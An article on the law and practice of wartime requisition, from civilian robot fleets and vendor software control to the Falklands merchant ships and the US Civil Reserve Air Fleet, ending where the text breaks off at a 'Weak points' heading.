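# Civilian robot fleets in wartime: requisition, conversion and vendor control

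## What requisition is and why robots make it harder

A requisition is a compulsory order by which a state takes the use, and sometimes the ownership, of private property for public need, normally with payment. In many countries, the law already allows a government at war to order a company to hand over a thousand delivery drones or driverless cars. Armies have requisitioned horses, carts, ships, buildings and trucks, and lawmakers wrote most of the rules with such property in mind. The rules fit robots less well, because much of what makes a robot work is outside the machine.

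States still plan for requisition. In January 2026 Forsvaret, the Norwegian armed forces, was sending letters to warn people that it might take over their homes, vehicles, boats or machinery in a war. Euronews (2026) put the number of these notices at around 13,500 for the year. Each is valid for one year, and about two-thirds renewed earlier ones. Forsvaret can also earmark factories, labour and production services. A notice has no effect in peacetime, and owners have to act on it only once the King in Council (the government in formal session) decides that the forces may requisition. Forsvaret defends the system as cheaper than buying and storing extra equipment. Civilian robots are attractive for the same reason, because somebody else has paid for them and keeps them running.

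### Six ways to get a machine

| Route | What the state gets | The owner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Ownership, at an agreed price | Free to refuse |
| Contracted reserve | Equipment promised in advance for an emergency, in return for peacetime business | Free to join, bound afterwards |
| Priority order | First place in the queue: the company must accept and fill the government's contract ahead of other customers | None, though the company keeps its property |
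| Requisition of use | The machine for a time, normally for payment | None |
| Expropriation | Permanent ownership, normally for compensation | None |
| Capture | An enemy's machine, under the law of war | None |

Merchant ships are the classic case of requisition, and the US Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the military, is the best-known contracted reserve. For robots, the routes differ most in what happens to the company afterwards. A company that sells machines, or supplies them under a reserve contract or a priority order, remains a supplier and has a commercial reason to keep accounts open and software up to date, but one that has lost its fleet to requisition or expropriation may not. When robots are captured, the vendor (the company that makes a robot or supplies its software) may be on the other side of the war.

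Requisitioning the use of property and taking ownership of it are less distinct than the table suggests. Under the original bill for Germany's Federal Requisition Act of 1956, preserved in the Bundestag's papers, the state could take ownership of movable property only if it needed to consume it or use it for a long time. A later amending bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesleistungsgesetzes*, still listed transfers for use separately from transfers of ownership. That distinction works for a truck, which usually comes back. But a small drone sent over a front line may make only a few flights, so an order to lend it is close to expropriation with payment later.

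### Four questions

Four questions apply whenever a state takes civilian machines. May the state take them (legal authority)? Will they work once taken (working control)? What must change before they are useful to an armed force (conversion)? Can the state replace losses and find crews (replacement)?

The legal authority to requisition robots often depends on wording that was not written with them in mind. Germany's act, in the version that the University of Trier's *Bundesleistungsgesetz* (1961) reproduces, allows requisition for defence purposes in general terms. Denmark's rules were narrower. According to DK Havenergi's *The defense will be able to take over schools and ports* (2026), a Danish trade-press report from February, the armed forces could take over a citizen's property in war with full compensation, but not that of companies, associations or public authorities. This meant they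 could requisition a hobbyist's drone but not a company's fleet. The defence minister, Troels Lund Poulsen, had introduced a bill to replace "citizens" with "anyone".

Foreign ownership does not by itself protect a fleet. Under the right of angary, an old rule, a state at war may seize and use property on its territory that belongs to citizens of a neutral country, but it must pay them.

Austria's Military Powers Act is a detailed example of a modern requisition law. Under section 27, in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's copy, the army may take things together with their accessories and spare parts, and make any alterations to them that are indispensable to its mission. It may also demand services that a company performs in the ordinary course of its business. JUSLINE's *§ 27 MBG Leistungen*, an entry in an Austrian legal database, has the same wording as of July 2024. The army may use these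 powers only when it cannot otherwise meet a military need fully and in time. In choosing what to take, it must put military suitability first, then should prefer owners whom the loss would hurt least and objects that serve no professional purpose. This preference gives some protection to a company whose robots are its business. Owners can claim compensation for lost value, lost earnings, damage and destruction, according to JUSLINE's *§ 46 MBG Anspruch und Höhe*.

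Several of these provisions are awkward to apply to driverless cars. The registered keeper must hand over a vehicle, while the duty to perform a service falls on the owner of the business that performs it. If one company runs the cars and another supplies their software, the army would need two orders, and an Austrian order would be hard to enforce against a software company with no presence in Austria. The act also exempts public communications providers, as far as they need their resources for that task, and public transport companies, as far as they maintain vital transport. The first exemption covers the mobile network that the cars rely on, and a robotaxi company could try to invoke the second. It is unclear from the wording whether a password or a cryptographic key counts as an "accessory".

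Before the army takes an object, the act lets officials demand information about its condition, value and legal relationships, and inspect it to see whether it suits the purpose. If it proves unsuitable on delivery, the army must return it at once and the order lapses, under a further provision in JUSLINE. A robot that arrives locked would seem to be unsuitable.

### A truck in 1940 and a robot today

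When an army took a truck from a haulage firm in 1940, possession gave it practically full working control. A soldier who could drive one truck could drive another. The truck burned fuel the army already bought, a mechanic could repair it with ordinary tools, and a driver could find the way with a paper map. The maker could not access the truck after selling it.

An army can own a driverless car without being able to control it. The fleet operator, the company that runs the cars day to day, sends them instructions through accounts on its own or the vendor's servers, so a person standing beside the car with the legal papers cannot give it a destination. The car's software also usually carries a digital signature, which the vendor computes from the program with a secret key. The car's computer checks the signature with a matching public key and will not run the program if anyone has changed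 it without the secret key. To install its own program, the army would therefore have to get the key, find a flaw in the check or replace the computer.

Many driverless cars also depend on a detailed map that the company made beforehand. They compare it with what their sensors detect and drive themselves only inside the mapped area, which probably covers a city but not the road to a front. When a car cannot interpret something, remote staff look through its cameras and advise it. The video and advice travel over a data link, usually the mobile network, which an enemy can jam or bomb. Soldiers could drive some models by hand, but the army would then be using them as ordinary cars.

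Robots vary widely in how much they depend on their vendors. Many small camera drones fly from a hand controller with no connection to a company, and home-made drones can run open-source flight software. Vendors can stop some other machines remotely by locking an account or withdrawing a service. Where dependence is high, the state needs the engineers, servers and remote staff as well as the machines, so taking the fleet is closer to taking over a company than to seizing its vehicles. Some requisition laws, such as Austria's, extend to these services, but compelling skilled people to work well is harder than seizing equipment.

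An army with working control of a civilian robot may still need to convert it for military use by changing its hardware, software, crew and procedures. A parcel drone may need a different release mechanism, a radio that resists jamming and a crew that knows how to avoid being seen. Some vendors design against such changes. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, list safeguards that robot makers can use to limit misuse. These include geo-fencing (software limits on where a machine will operate), anti-tamper mechanisms and licence terms, such as Boston Dynamics' ban on weaponising its general-purpose robots. A state can override a licence term by law, but a legal right to alter a robot does not give the army the skill to remove geo-fencing or anti-tamper devices.

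A requisition order supplies machines only once. After that, the army depends on factories for replacements, and those factories may be abroad. Under the Austrian act, the army may take spare parts only for objects it has also taken, so it could not use the act to gather parts for robots it already owned. Crews are also scarce. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms for armies and emergency services, treats a swarm as part of an organisation with defined roles, operating procedures, training, certification and a system for reviewing what went wrong. An army that requisitions the drones gets none of this. It could supply much of it if it had practised with similar machines in peacetime, but otherwise it would be learning during the war.

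### Dual-use

"Dual-use" describes things with both civilian and military uses. According to Righetti and Boulanin, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. Righetti and Boulanin use it more broadly, for any technology with a benign primary purpose and a possible harmful use that its developers did not intend. In export law the term is narrower and covers goods that need a licence because an army could use them.

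Little may separate the civilian and military uses of robot software. The Robot Operating System, an open set of programs that researchers wrote for civilian robots, now has a military branch called ROS-M. Because the code is open, a military can adapt it without asking anybody. This is much easier than converting a finished product whose vendor controls access to its software, so a robot's dual-use character depends on who can change it as well as on what it can carry.

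However, the label is weak evidence of usefulness. A delivery fleet is part of a country's latent military capacity, meaning equipment, skills and production that could be put to military use but do not count as armed forces. How much of that capacity a state could use in a given month depends on the answers to the four questions above.

### When a civilian machine becomes a target

Taking a machine for military use also changes its status under the law of war. The main rule is Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under it, an object is a military objective, which an enemy may attack, only if it passes two tests. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Everything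 else is a civilian object. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* describes this definition as customary law too, binding even on states that never ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

A drone that carries groceries is therefore a civilian object, while the same drone carrying ammunition to a unit contributes to military action by its use, whether or not it has been requisitioned. A requisitioned van that stands unused in a depot far from the fighting may fail the second test, and a van whose owner volunteers it to haul shells can pass both without any order. Advance earmarking, as in Norway, is a harder case. Lawyers usually read "purpose" as intended future use, so an attacker might argue that an earmarked fleet already qualifies as a military objective. That argument looks weak until the notice takes effect, because the military advantage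 must exist at the time of the attack.

Mixed fleets pose the greater danger to civilians. An army might take half of a company's identical white cars and leave the rest in service. Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt must presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not serving the enemy's military action, and Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. These duties legally protect the cars left in service, but a drone operator with a few seconds of video may not be able to tell them from the ones the army took.

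Lawyers call a control centre that serves both halves a "dual-use object", a different sense of the term from the one in export law. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, notes how hard it is to apply the definition of a military objective to networks that carry civilian and military traffic together. Even if the centre qualifies, an attacker must refrain when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct advantage anticipated. The staff inside remain civilians and lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Steering a drone onto a target counts as direct participation, but it is much less clear whether helping a supply van past a fallen tree does.

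### Machines in occupied territory

A state's own requisition law governs what it takes at home. The regulations annexed to *Hague Convention IV* (1907; University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) limit what an army can take in enemy territory it holds. They forbid the confiscation of private property, but two articles leave an occupier considerable room to take it.

Under Article 52, an occupier may requisition goods or services only for the needs of its army, on the authority of the local commander and in proportion to the country's resources. It should pay in cash where possible, or else give a receipt and pay as soon as it can. It may not demand anything that would oblige the inhabitants to take part in military operations against their own country.

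Under Article 53, which covers seizure, an occupier may take possession of the enemy state's means of transport and any other movable state property that could serve military operations. It may also seize privately owned arms and munitions, as well as private appliances on land, at sea or in the air that are "adapted for the transmission of news, or for the transport of persons or things". It must return this private property, and compensation is settled when peace is made. The International Committee of the Red Cross's text of the *Regulations* (1907) has the same wording.

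Article 53 of the Hague Regulations covers appliances for transporting persons or things on land or by air. That includes driverless taxis and delivery drones, although the drafters were thinking of railways and telegraphs. A humanoid robot that stacks shelves fits the article less easily, and an occupier would probably have to requisition it under Article 52 and pay for it promptly.

Neither article gives the occupier much help in gaining working control. It could demand the services of a fleet's remote staff, but not to guide vehicles in operations against their own country. Under Article 44 it may not force inhabitants to give information about the other side's army or defences, which could include street images the cars recorded before the invasion. Under Article 42 an occupation extends only to territory where the hostile army has established its authority and can exercise it, so an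 occupier could lawfully seize every delivery drone in a city but have no power under these rules to make a vendor outside that territory unlock them.

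## Merchant ships taken up for war

Britain's requisition of civilian ships for the Falklands War is the best-documented modern case. Argentina invaded the islands on 2 April 1982, and Britain had to send an army 8,000 miles to retake them, but its navy had too few transports. Within days the government began taking merchant ships into service. They served as troop carriers, tankers, aircraft ferries, minesweepers and a hospital ship. Admiral Sir John Fieldhouse, who commanded the fleet, said that the operation could not have gone ahead without them.

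### The order of 4 April

The government requisitioned ships under the Royal Prerogative, a body of old Crown powers that ministers now exercise, so it did not need a new Act of Parliament. The Queen made an Order in Council on the evening of 4 April, according to the task force commander's despatch in The London Gazette (1982). Officials had probably kept a text ready. The Privy Council's *Requisitioning of Ships Order 1969* (1969), a draft for use if an invasion of Hong Kong became imminent, has almost the same wording as the 1982 order.

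Chadwick quotes the main terms in *Merchant Ship 'Conversion' in Warfare*, a legal study of the episode. Ministers could requisition any British ship, and anything on board, wherever the ship was. "Requisition" meant either taking possession or requiring the owner to place the ship at the government's disposal. Britain mostly did the latter. When the government requisitioned the liner Queen Elizabeth 2 on 3 May, it told the owner, Cunard, to place the ship at its disposal "forthwith". A Cunard captain stayed in command throughout, so working control remained with people who knew the ship.

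A trade minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1982) that the order applied only to British ships, although the royal prerogative covered any merchant ship within British jurisdiction in war or acute emergency. Neither covered a British-owned ship at sea under a foreign flag. At least one vessel, the support ship Stena Inspector, moved from the Swedish to the British register before the government took it up.

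### Which ships, and on what terms

By 16 June 1982, two days after the Argentine surrender, the British government had requisitioned 24 ships and chartered 28, according to Hansard. The Ministry of Defence's official account, *The Falklands Campaign* (1982), says 45 deployed, carrying 9,000 people, 100,000 tons of freight and 95 aircraft. The *Battle Atlas of the Falklands War 1982* counts 40 that reached the South Atlantic before the surrender, totalling over 500,000 gross tons. The totals differ because some ships did not go all the way and others arrived after the fighting. That December a defence minister gave Parliament a list of 50 ships, recorded in Hansard, which shows how varied they were.

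| Type | Ships | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger liners | 3 | Troops; one served as a hospital ship |
| Tankers | 15 | Fuel |
| Roll-on roll-off and container ships | 9 | Aircraft, vehicles and stores |
| Passenger and cargo ships | 4 | Troops; one supported minesweepers |
| General cargo ships | 6 | Stores |
| Offshore support ships | 4 | Repairs, mooring and salvage |
| Tugs | 3 | Towing |
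| Trawlers | 5 | Minesweeping |
| Cable ship | 1 | Carrying despatches |

The government seems to have chosen between chartering and requisitioning ships on practical grounds. According to the *Battle Atlas*, it chartered ships that were available and requisitioned those already under contract to others. The lists for 29 April in Hansard fit this, with eight BP tankers on charter and the liners, tugs and trawlers requisitioned. Requisitioning let the government go ahead of the owner's other customers, and it probably also gave the owner a legal excuse for breaking their contracts.

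### Conversion in days

The liner Canberra sailed from Southampton on 9 April, five days after the order, with two new flight decks and three battalions of marines and paratroopers, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. Workers converted the Queen Elizabeth 2 in eight days, cutting away large parts of the superstructure to fit two helicopter pads and finding room for 1,000 camp beds. About a third of the 50 ships on the December list received helicopter decks, and two others already had them. The Ministry of Defence also had freshwater plants and radio, navigation and encryption equipment installed. Its converted trawlers swept about ten mines.

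Nearly every ship also needed gear for replenishment at sea, the transfer of fuel and stores between ships under way. Chapman, whose navy office ran the work, describes it in *Merchant Ships Conversion for R.A.S*. The office often had only a general plan of a ship, or no drawings at all, so it sent a technical officer and a seamanship adviser to inspect each one, as far away as Germany and the Mediterranean. They looked for structure strong enough to hold a heavy line between two moving ships, and where there was none, the dockyard built a short mast. Merchant ships take on fuel in harbour through connections near the waterline, so workers laid new pipes up to the deck. When hoses did not fit, the dockyards made adaptors.

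The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the Royal Navy judged only one in four of the merchant ships it inspected suitable for military use. Most of those that passed could receive fuel and stores at sea but could not refuel a warship. Only two tankers, British Tamar and British Esk, could do that directly, because planners had designed and tested the equipment for a NATO war and then stored it. One of them refuelled a frigate in a force 10 gale. The other six BP tankers of the same class went without the equipment because it took too long to make.

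The Ministry of Defence admits that it often accepted lower engineering and safety standards to get the ships converted quickly, and calls the flight decks invaluable but no substitute for proper ones. But the work was cutting, welding and pipe-laying, which any shipyard could do without help from the ship's builder.

### Crews and owners

The order covered ships and other property but not people, and the civilian crews were volunteers. About 650 of the Queen Elizabeth 2's crew agreed to go. Merchant seamen received a 150% pay premium, and once the government declared them on active service, they were subject to naval law under the Naval Discipline Act. Each ship carried a small naval party. Historical RFA, a history site for the Royal Fleet Auxiliary (the navy's civilian-crewed supply fleet), counts 26 ships that also had auxiliary staff aboard to advise on refuelling or help with communications.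 The exceptions were the trawlers, which the navy commissioned as warships and crewed with its own sailors.

The Compensation (Defence) Act 1939 entitled owners to compensation and provided tribunals for disputes, as the prime minister told Parliament (Hansard). Parliament had written the act for total war, and it did not fully suit the conflict of 1982. According to Chadwick, the government arranged from the start to pay owners without interruption. It covered only the operating costs of requisitioned ships but paid commercial rates for chartered ones, so requisition was cheaper. By mid-May the fees for 51 ships had reached £30 million. Britain's war-risk insurers soon stopped offering cover, so only the state could carry the risk of loss.

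The owners also wanted their ships back in service. The Queen Elizabeth 2 returned to cruising on 15 August after a £7 million refit. The government paid £2 million, and the rest was for Cunard's own improvements.

### The loss of the Atlantic Conveyor

On the evening of 25 May, Argentine aircraft hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a Cunard cargo ship, with two Exocet anti-ship missiles north-east of the islands. Twelve men died, including the master, Ian North, and the ship sank a few days later.

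The ship had been laid up in Liverpool in mid-April. According to Think Defence, a defence website that draws on the official Board of Inquiry, Devonport dockyard needed ten days to turn it into an aircraft ferry, with a flying deck and rows of containers for shelter and storage. It carried 14 Harrier jets south, and all had left by 21 May. Its main task was complete when the missiles struck, but much of the army's equipment was still aboard. Hansard records the loss of three Chinook heavy-lift helicopters, six smaller Wessex helicopters, construction equipment, aircraft spares, refuelling equipment, ammunition, food and tents.

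Planners had made the ship more dangerous by changing its job halfway through the conversion. At meetings on 17 and 20 April, they decided to fill the spare cargo space with stores, when it was too late to build a protected magazine. Dockers loaded 600 cluster bombs, along with rocket motors and grenades, in ordinary containers. After the missiles hit, the crew could not control the fires, and the captain ordered them to abandon ship about 25 minutes after the alarm.

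Several things left the Atlantic Conveyor exposed. The task force had no airborne early-warning aircraft, so it could seldom detect low-flying attackers in time to intercept them. Warships fired chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar, to divert the incoming missiles. The missiles changed course but flew through the chaff cloud and then locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor. The British had only two frigates in the area with the Sea Wolf missile, the best defence against such an attack, and were using them to protect warships. A third arrived the next day. The Atlantic Conveyor was due to move in to San Carlos, the landing site, to unload on the night of the attack.

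The ship also had no decoys or weapons. The Times reported in 2007, citing the newly released inquiry, that Ministry of Defence lawyers had feared it was illegal to arm a merchant ship. This legal concern probably explains less than the headline suggested, because a few other requisitioned ships carried defensive weapons, and the container ship Astronomer received self-defence equipment before it sailed in June. Light guns would have had little chance against an Exocet. Decoys might have helped, but only if someone aboard had known in time that a missile was coming.

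The loss of the helicopters caused most of the harm to the land campaign. Commanders had planned to fly whole battalions forward in the Chinooks, but most of the infantry had to walk up to 50 miles across East Falkland. The Ministry of Defence says that the loss effectively ruled out moving most of the 5th Infantry Brigade by air, so much of it went round the coast by sea. On 8 June Argentine aircraft bombed two landing ships at Fitzroy, Sir Galahad and Sir Tristram, and 50 men died. The lack of Chinooks contributed to these deaths, as did bad weather that had delayed the move and the commander's decision to push forward quickly.

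One of the *Atlantic Conveyor*'s four Chinooks escaped because it was in the air when the missiles hit. It flew 109 hours without its spares or ground support and carried about 80 armed troops on one flight. The other three might not have quadrupled this effort, because the equipment for storing and pumping fuel ashore also sank with the ship. A summary of the Ministry of Defence's *Logistic implication of the loss of MV Atlantic Conveyor* quotes the judgement that the loss brought "serious operational penalties" but was not "catastrophic". The ministry's minute left out the helicopters, so it understates the harm.

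### When a merchant ship becomes a warship

The lawyers' worry about weapons had an old source. Until the mid-nineteenth century, states at war licensed privateers, private ships that attacked enemy trade and kept a share of what they captured. The Declaration of Paris abolished the practice in 1856, but suspicion lasted. In 1870 the German states offered shipowners 10% of a ship's value in advance, plus a bounty for each French warship destroyed, and other governments objected that this was privateering again. Hague Convention VII of 1907 tried to settle the matter by setting six conditions for turning a merchant ship into a warship:

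1. The state whose flag the ship flies must have direct authority over it, immediate control of it and responsibility for it.
2. The ship must carry the outward marks of that state's warships.
3. The commander must be a commissioned officer on the state's list of naval officers.
4. The crew must be under military discipline.
5. The ship must obey the laws and customs of war.
6. The state must announce the conversion in its list of warships as soon as possible.

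A merchant ship that meets the conditions of Hague Convention VII of 1907 gains a warship's rights, including the right to attack and to stop and search other vessels. The delegates who negotiated the convention could not agree on where conversion might take place. The Oxford Manual of 1913, a non-binding code, would have forbidden it on the high seas or in neutral waters.

Most of the 1982 ships met only some of the conditions. Their crews were under naval discipline and the navy had overall control of their voyages, but the ships had civilian masters and flew the merchant navy's Red Ensign. The Queen Elizabeth 2 flew it while carrying an infantry brigade. Chadwick argues that this arrangement carelessly endangered the people on board, because Argentina could have treated the flag as a false claim to civilian status.

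Carrying troops makes a ship a military objective whatever its flag, so a naval ensign would not have protected the British merchant ships. Their crews, if captured, were entitled to prisoner-of-war status under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949. Hague Convention VII of 1907, which sets six conditions for converting a merchant ship into a warship, mattered more for a ship's right to attack than for its protection, and the British ships were there as transports. The convention would be harder to apply to an uncrewed boat that a navy wanted to arm, because two of the conditions assume a commander and crew.

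### Whole merchant fleets in the world wars

Britain requisitioned a few dozen ships in 1982 and left the rest in trade, but in both world wars it ended up controlling almost the whole merchant fleet. In August 1914 the Admiralty began requisitioning the ships it needed, at fixed rates that soon fell far below market rates. This was unfair to the owners whose ships it took, and the other owners remained free to choose profitable cargoes over necessary ones. From 1917 a Shipping Controller, the Glasgow shipowner Joseph Maclay, extended requisition to nearly all ocean-going ships, and owners ran them on the state's instructions. Britain returned to this system early in 1940. From 1941 it also kept seamen in a paid reserve pool between voyages and could direct them to a ship, so it no longer relied on volunteers.

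In August 1917 the United States Shipping Board took over more than 400 ships that American yards were building, many for foreign customers, and that autumn it requisitioned the country's larger ocean-going vessels. Norwegian owners who lost their building contracts took their claim to arbitration, and in 1922 a tribunal at The Hague ordered the United States to pay them about $12 million. In 1942 the new War Shipping Administration took control of the American merchant fleet and paid shipping companies to operate it as agents.

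Systems for taking up merchant ships in wartime could survive heavy losses because governments also controlled shipbuilding and escorts. Enemy action sank more than 11 million tons of British merchant shipping in the Second World War. American yards built 2,710 Liberty ships, a standard cargo design, to help replace the Allies' losses.

When their own fleets were not enough, belligerents used neutral ships under the right of angary. In December 1870 Prussian troops sank six British coal ships in the Seine to block the river against French gunboats, and Prussia paid for them. The largest use of angary came in March 1918, when many neutral Dutch ships lay idle in Allied ports while governments argued over trade. President Woodrow Wilson ordered the seizure of 87 of them in American ports, and Britain took those within its reach. The Dutch government protested. The United States promised compensation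 and provision for ships the enemy sank, and put its own sailors on many of the seized ships. Angary had once let a belligerent force the crew to serve as well, but by the twentieth century lawyers accepted that it covered only the property.

A ship seized in port under angary could come without a crew, but a trained crew could usually sail it. Conversion could still go wrong. The United States seized the French liner Normandie in New York in December 1941. Two months later, as workers converted the ship into a troopship, sparks from a torch set fire to a pile of life jackets. The Normandie capsized at its pier and never sailed again.

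### The American power today, and the war with Iran

Congress kept a permanent version of these powers. Section 56301 of title 46 of the U.S. Code, which descends from a 1936 act, allows the Secretary of Transportation to requisition ships when the President proclaims a national emergency or proclaims that national security makes it advisable, so the country need not be at war. The power covers ships that are owned by American citizens, on the American register or under construction in the United States. The secretary may take ownership of a ship or only its use. If he takes only its use, he must offer a charter to whoever is entitled to the ship, according to the U.S. Code's *Emergency Acquisition of Vessels*.

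The U.S. Code's *Emergency foreign vessel acquisition*, section 56309 of the same title, adds a domestic form of angary. While the main requisition power is available, the President may take foreign-owned merchant ships that are idle in American waters, for just compensation, if he finds them necessary to national defence. A foreign ship loading cargo does not seem to qualify. American law defines "vessel" broadly enough that these sections could probably cover uncrewed boats, but they give no power over land vehicles or factories.

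No government appears to have requisitioned merchant ships from trade between the start of 2025 and November 2026, even during the war with Iran. The nearest case came in August 2026, when the US Maritime Administration activated the Empire State, a training ship serving a college in New York, for about 170 days. But the government had built the ship for such missions, as The Maritime Executive's *MARAD Calls Up Training Ship Empire State for Federal Service* explains, so it was calling up its own property.

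The United States used other methods in the conflict, including capture. Its forces stopped tankers under a blockade of Iran, and officials moved to revive prize courts, which decide who owns a captured ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Moves to Revive Prize Courts for Vessel Seizures*. To move its own energy supplies, the government also relaxed the Jones Act, which reserves domestic sea trade for American ships. The Maritime Executive's *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver Into 2027* (2026) reports that foreign-crewed tankers may keep carrying energy cargo between American ports. The government has less reason to requisition American ships when it can hire foreign ones.

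### What carried over

The merchant ships of 1982 moved easily from trade to war because they brought much of what they needed to operate with them. Ships that could cross the Atlantic to New York could also reach the Falklands. Merchant officers had the same navigation skills as naval officers and needed no company map or remote staff. Most importantly, experienced crews agreed to stay. If they had refused, the navy could have sailed five trawlers itself, but it would have struggled to run 15 tankers and three liners.

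The Atlantic Conveyor was built without a warship's magazines, decoys or means of surviving a hit, and ten days in a dockyard were not enough to add them. Each escort assigned to a merchant ship left one fewer for the aircraft carriers. A state that requisitions delivery robots to supply a front may likewise have to provide jammers, air defence and decoys to protect them.

Spare capacity also limited requisition. Britain's merchant fleet was already shrinking in 1982, and the Ministry of Defence met the Falklands task force's needs only by giving it priority for resources. The demand was also brief and fairly small. In the world wars, ships carrying troops could not bring in food or ore, so the state had to ration the whole fleet. Taking a ship laid up in Liverpool did little harm to the economy, whereas taking a fleet of delivery robots in daily use would interrupt its service.

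The ministry tried to deal with some of these problems before another war. Hansard records that it helped to pay for a replacement for the Atlantic Conveyor, whose planned features included a prefabricated helicopter deck, and took an option to use the ship for exercises each year. Chapman wanted shipbuilders to routinely fit simple refuelling points in new merchant ships. China has gone further with its civilian ferries, which its army uses in landing exercises. Such arrangements are closer to a contracted reserve than to requisition, and they let the armed forces try out the equipment before they need it in war.

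## The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is an American programme, dating from the early 1950s, in which airlines promise aircraft and crews to the military for emergencies in return for access to government business. The airlines agree their terms in advance, whereas Britain took up its merchant ships within days in 1982 and settled many details afterwards. The American government has activated the programme in only three crises. The rest of the time it buys the flights it needs, often from the same companies.

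### What each side gives

Air Mobility Command, the Air Force command that runs military transport aircraft, describes in *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* how an airline qualifies for the program. The airline needs full certification as a commercial carrier and a year of comparable commercial service. Military pilots and maintenance staff inspect its aircraft, training, crews and quality control, and a review board then decides whether to approve it. After that, the military reviews the airline's safety, performance and finances every six months.

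An approved airline pledges aircraft to one of three pools: long-range international, short-range international or domestic. Cargo aircraft need hardened floors and tie-downs to take military pallets. The airline must also supply qualified crews, so the military gets a working air transport service.

In return for offering aircraft, airlines get access to the government's peacetime airlift business, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. U.S. Transportation Command's *FY25 Award* (2024) lists 30 charter contracts that began on 1 October 2024, with a first term of two years and options to extend them to September 2030. The contracts also cover any period of activation. GovConWire (2024) put their combined value at $4 billion. The command's small-package contracts with FedEx, UPS and Polar are worth more. It extended them for four years in August 2026, with a face value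 of $5.7 billion, according to ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. Airlines in the programme can also compete to sell tickets to federal employees.

The government has traditionally divided much of the charter work by points, which airlines earn according to the size and usefulness of the aircraft they pledge. Air Mobility Command's *Air Force Announces CRAF Contracts valued at over 2.3 billion* notes that airlines may also contract as teams. A large passenger airline that does not want to fly troop charters can pledge its jets and let a charter company in its team do the flying, for a fee. Teams therefore bring in airlines that would otherwise have little interest in the program.

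### What happens in a call-up

The military asks for volunteers first and considers activation only if they cannot close the gap. Air Mobility Command then requests activation from U.S. Transportation Command, which moves forces for all the armed services. Its commander can activate any of the three stages with the approval of the Secretary of War (the renamed Secretary of Defense).

| Stage | Intended for | Activated |
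|---|---|---|
| I | Minor regional crises and disaster relief | 1990, 2003, 2021 |
| II | Major theatre war | 1991 |
| III | National mobilisation | Never |

An airline must have aircraft and crews ready within 24 to 72 hours of receiving a task, depending on the stage. It keeps operational control and civil status, and its own pilots and mechanics continue to operate the aircraft under civil aviation rules. The airline also has what Air Mobility Command calls a "first right of refusal based on operational risk".

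An airline that refuses for any other reason breaks its contract. The government can then end the contract, which also ends the airline's access to the peacetime work. Losing that work is probably the more effective threat. The Defense Production Act, the programme's legal basis, also gives the government compulsory powers.

Ordinary aviation policies exclude war damage, and insurers who sell war cover can withdraw it at short notice. Federal law allows the Transportation Department to insure aircraft on military business without charging a premium, and the military reimburses it for any claims. The US government therefore carries the war risk, as the British government did for merchant ships in 1982.

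### The size of the fleet

The programme reached 29 carriers in October 2024, the most on record, according to written evidence to the Senate from the head of Transportation Command (Reed, 2026, *Statement of General Randall Reed*). Reed called the programme "fully subscribed" and said activation would add 253 aircraft. The Mitchell Institute (2025), an air-power think tank, counted about 450 airliners from roughly 25 airlines.

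The difference probably comes from what each source counted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024) gave a total of 441 aircraft from 27 carriers, but a planning minimum of 256 "wide-body equivalents", a unit that puts aircraft of different sizes on one scale. Reed's figure is close to that minimum. The article also reported that civil carriers were moving more than 90% of the military's passengers and 40% of its cargo in daily traffic. Most of this was ordinary paid work.

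### The three activations

The government authorised the fleet in 1952, according to a 2024 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, and first activated it on 17 August 1990, two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. (The article also lists the Berlin Airlift as an activation, but that ended in 1949.) Stage I made 38 aircraft available, and stage II, added in January 1991 as the air war began, took the total above 100. Over the whole operation, civil aircraft carried about 62% of the passengers and 27% of the air cargo that went to the Gulf. Volunteers flew much of this traffic, so these figures overstate what the compulsory call-up achieved.

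In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the government activated stage I for passenger aircraft only. The order covered 47 aircraft and lasted until June. Civil carriers moved about 250,000 troops on roughly 1,600 flights. The military did not call up the stage I cargo aircraft because it could hire enough freighters on the market.

The third and smallest call-up came on 22 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin activated 18 aircraft, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. American, Atlas, Delta and Omni supplied three each, United four and Hawaiian two. Military aircraft flew people out to bases such as Ramstein in Germany, and the airliners took them on from there, so none of the airliners had to fly into Kabul. Transportation Command later asked whether the programme needed an overhaul, and a 2023 study concluded that the existing arrangement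 was sufficient.

### No call-up in the war with Iran

The government does not appear to have activated the fleet in 2026, although the war with Iran put heavy demands on military transport. Breaking Defense's *How tanking, airlift could be strained by Iran ops* (2026) reported in March that the Air Force had called up National Guard and Reserve transport crews. The experts it cited worried most about aerial refuelling tankers, which the civil fleet does not supply. Reed did not mention any activation in his evidence of 12 March, about two weeks into the war.

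The military was still buying flights through the programme in February 2026, when Kalitta Air, a cargo airline, won an order worth up to $1.6 million for air transport to Jordan. The government received four bids for the order, according to HigherGov (2026). The military had supplied Ukraine in a similar way. From February 2022 it gave the airlines classified briefings and asked for volunteers, and five companies came forward. By 2024 they were landing five or six freighters a day in Poland, and trucks and trains carried the supplies from there into Ukraine. After the attack on Israel in October 2023, the military again briefed the airlines and avoided activating the fleet.

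David Atkinson, who managed the programme in 2024, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he preferred volunteers because activation could needlessly damage the carriers' business. The threat of activation may still encourage airlines to volunteer, but peacetime contracts, good rates and regular briefings probably explain most of the voluntary flights.

### Weak points

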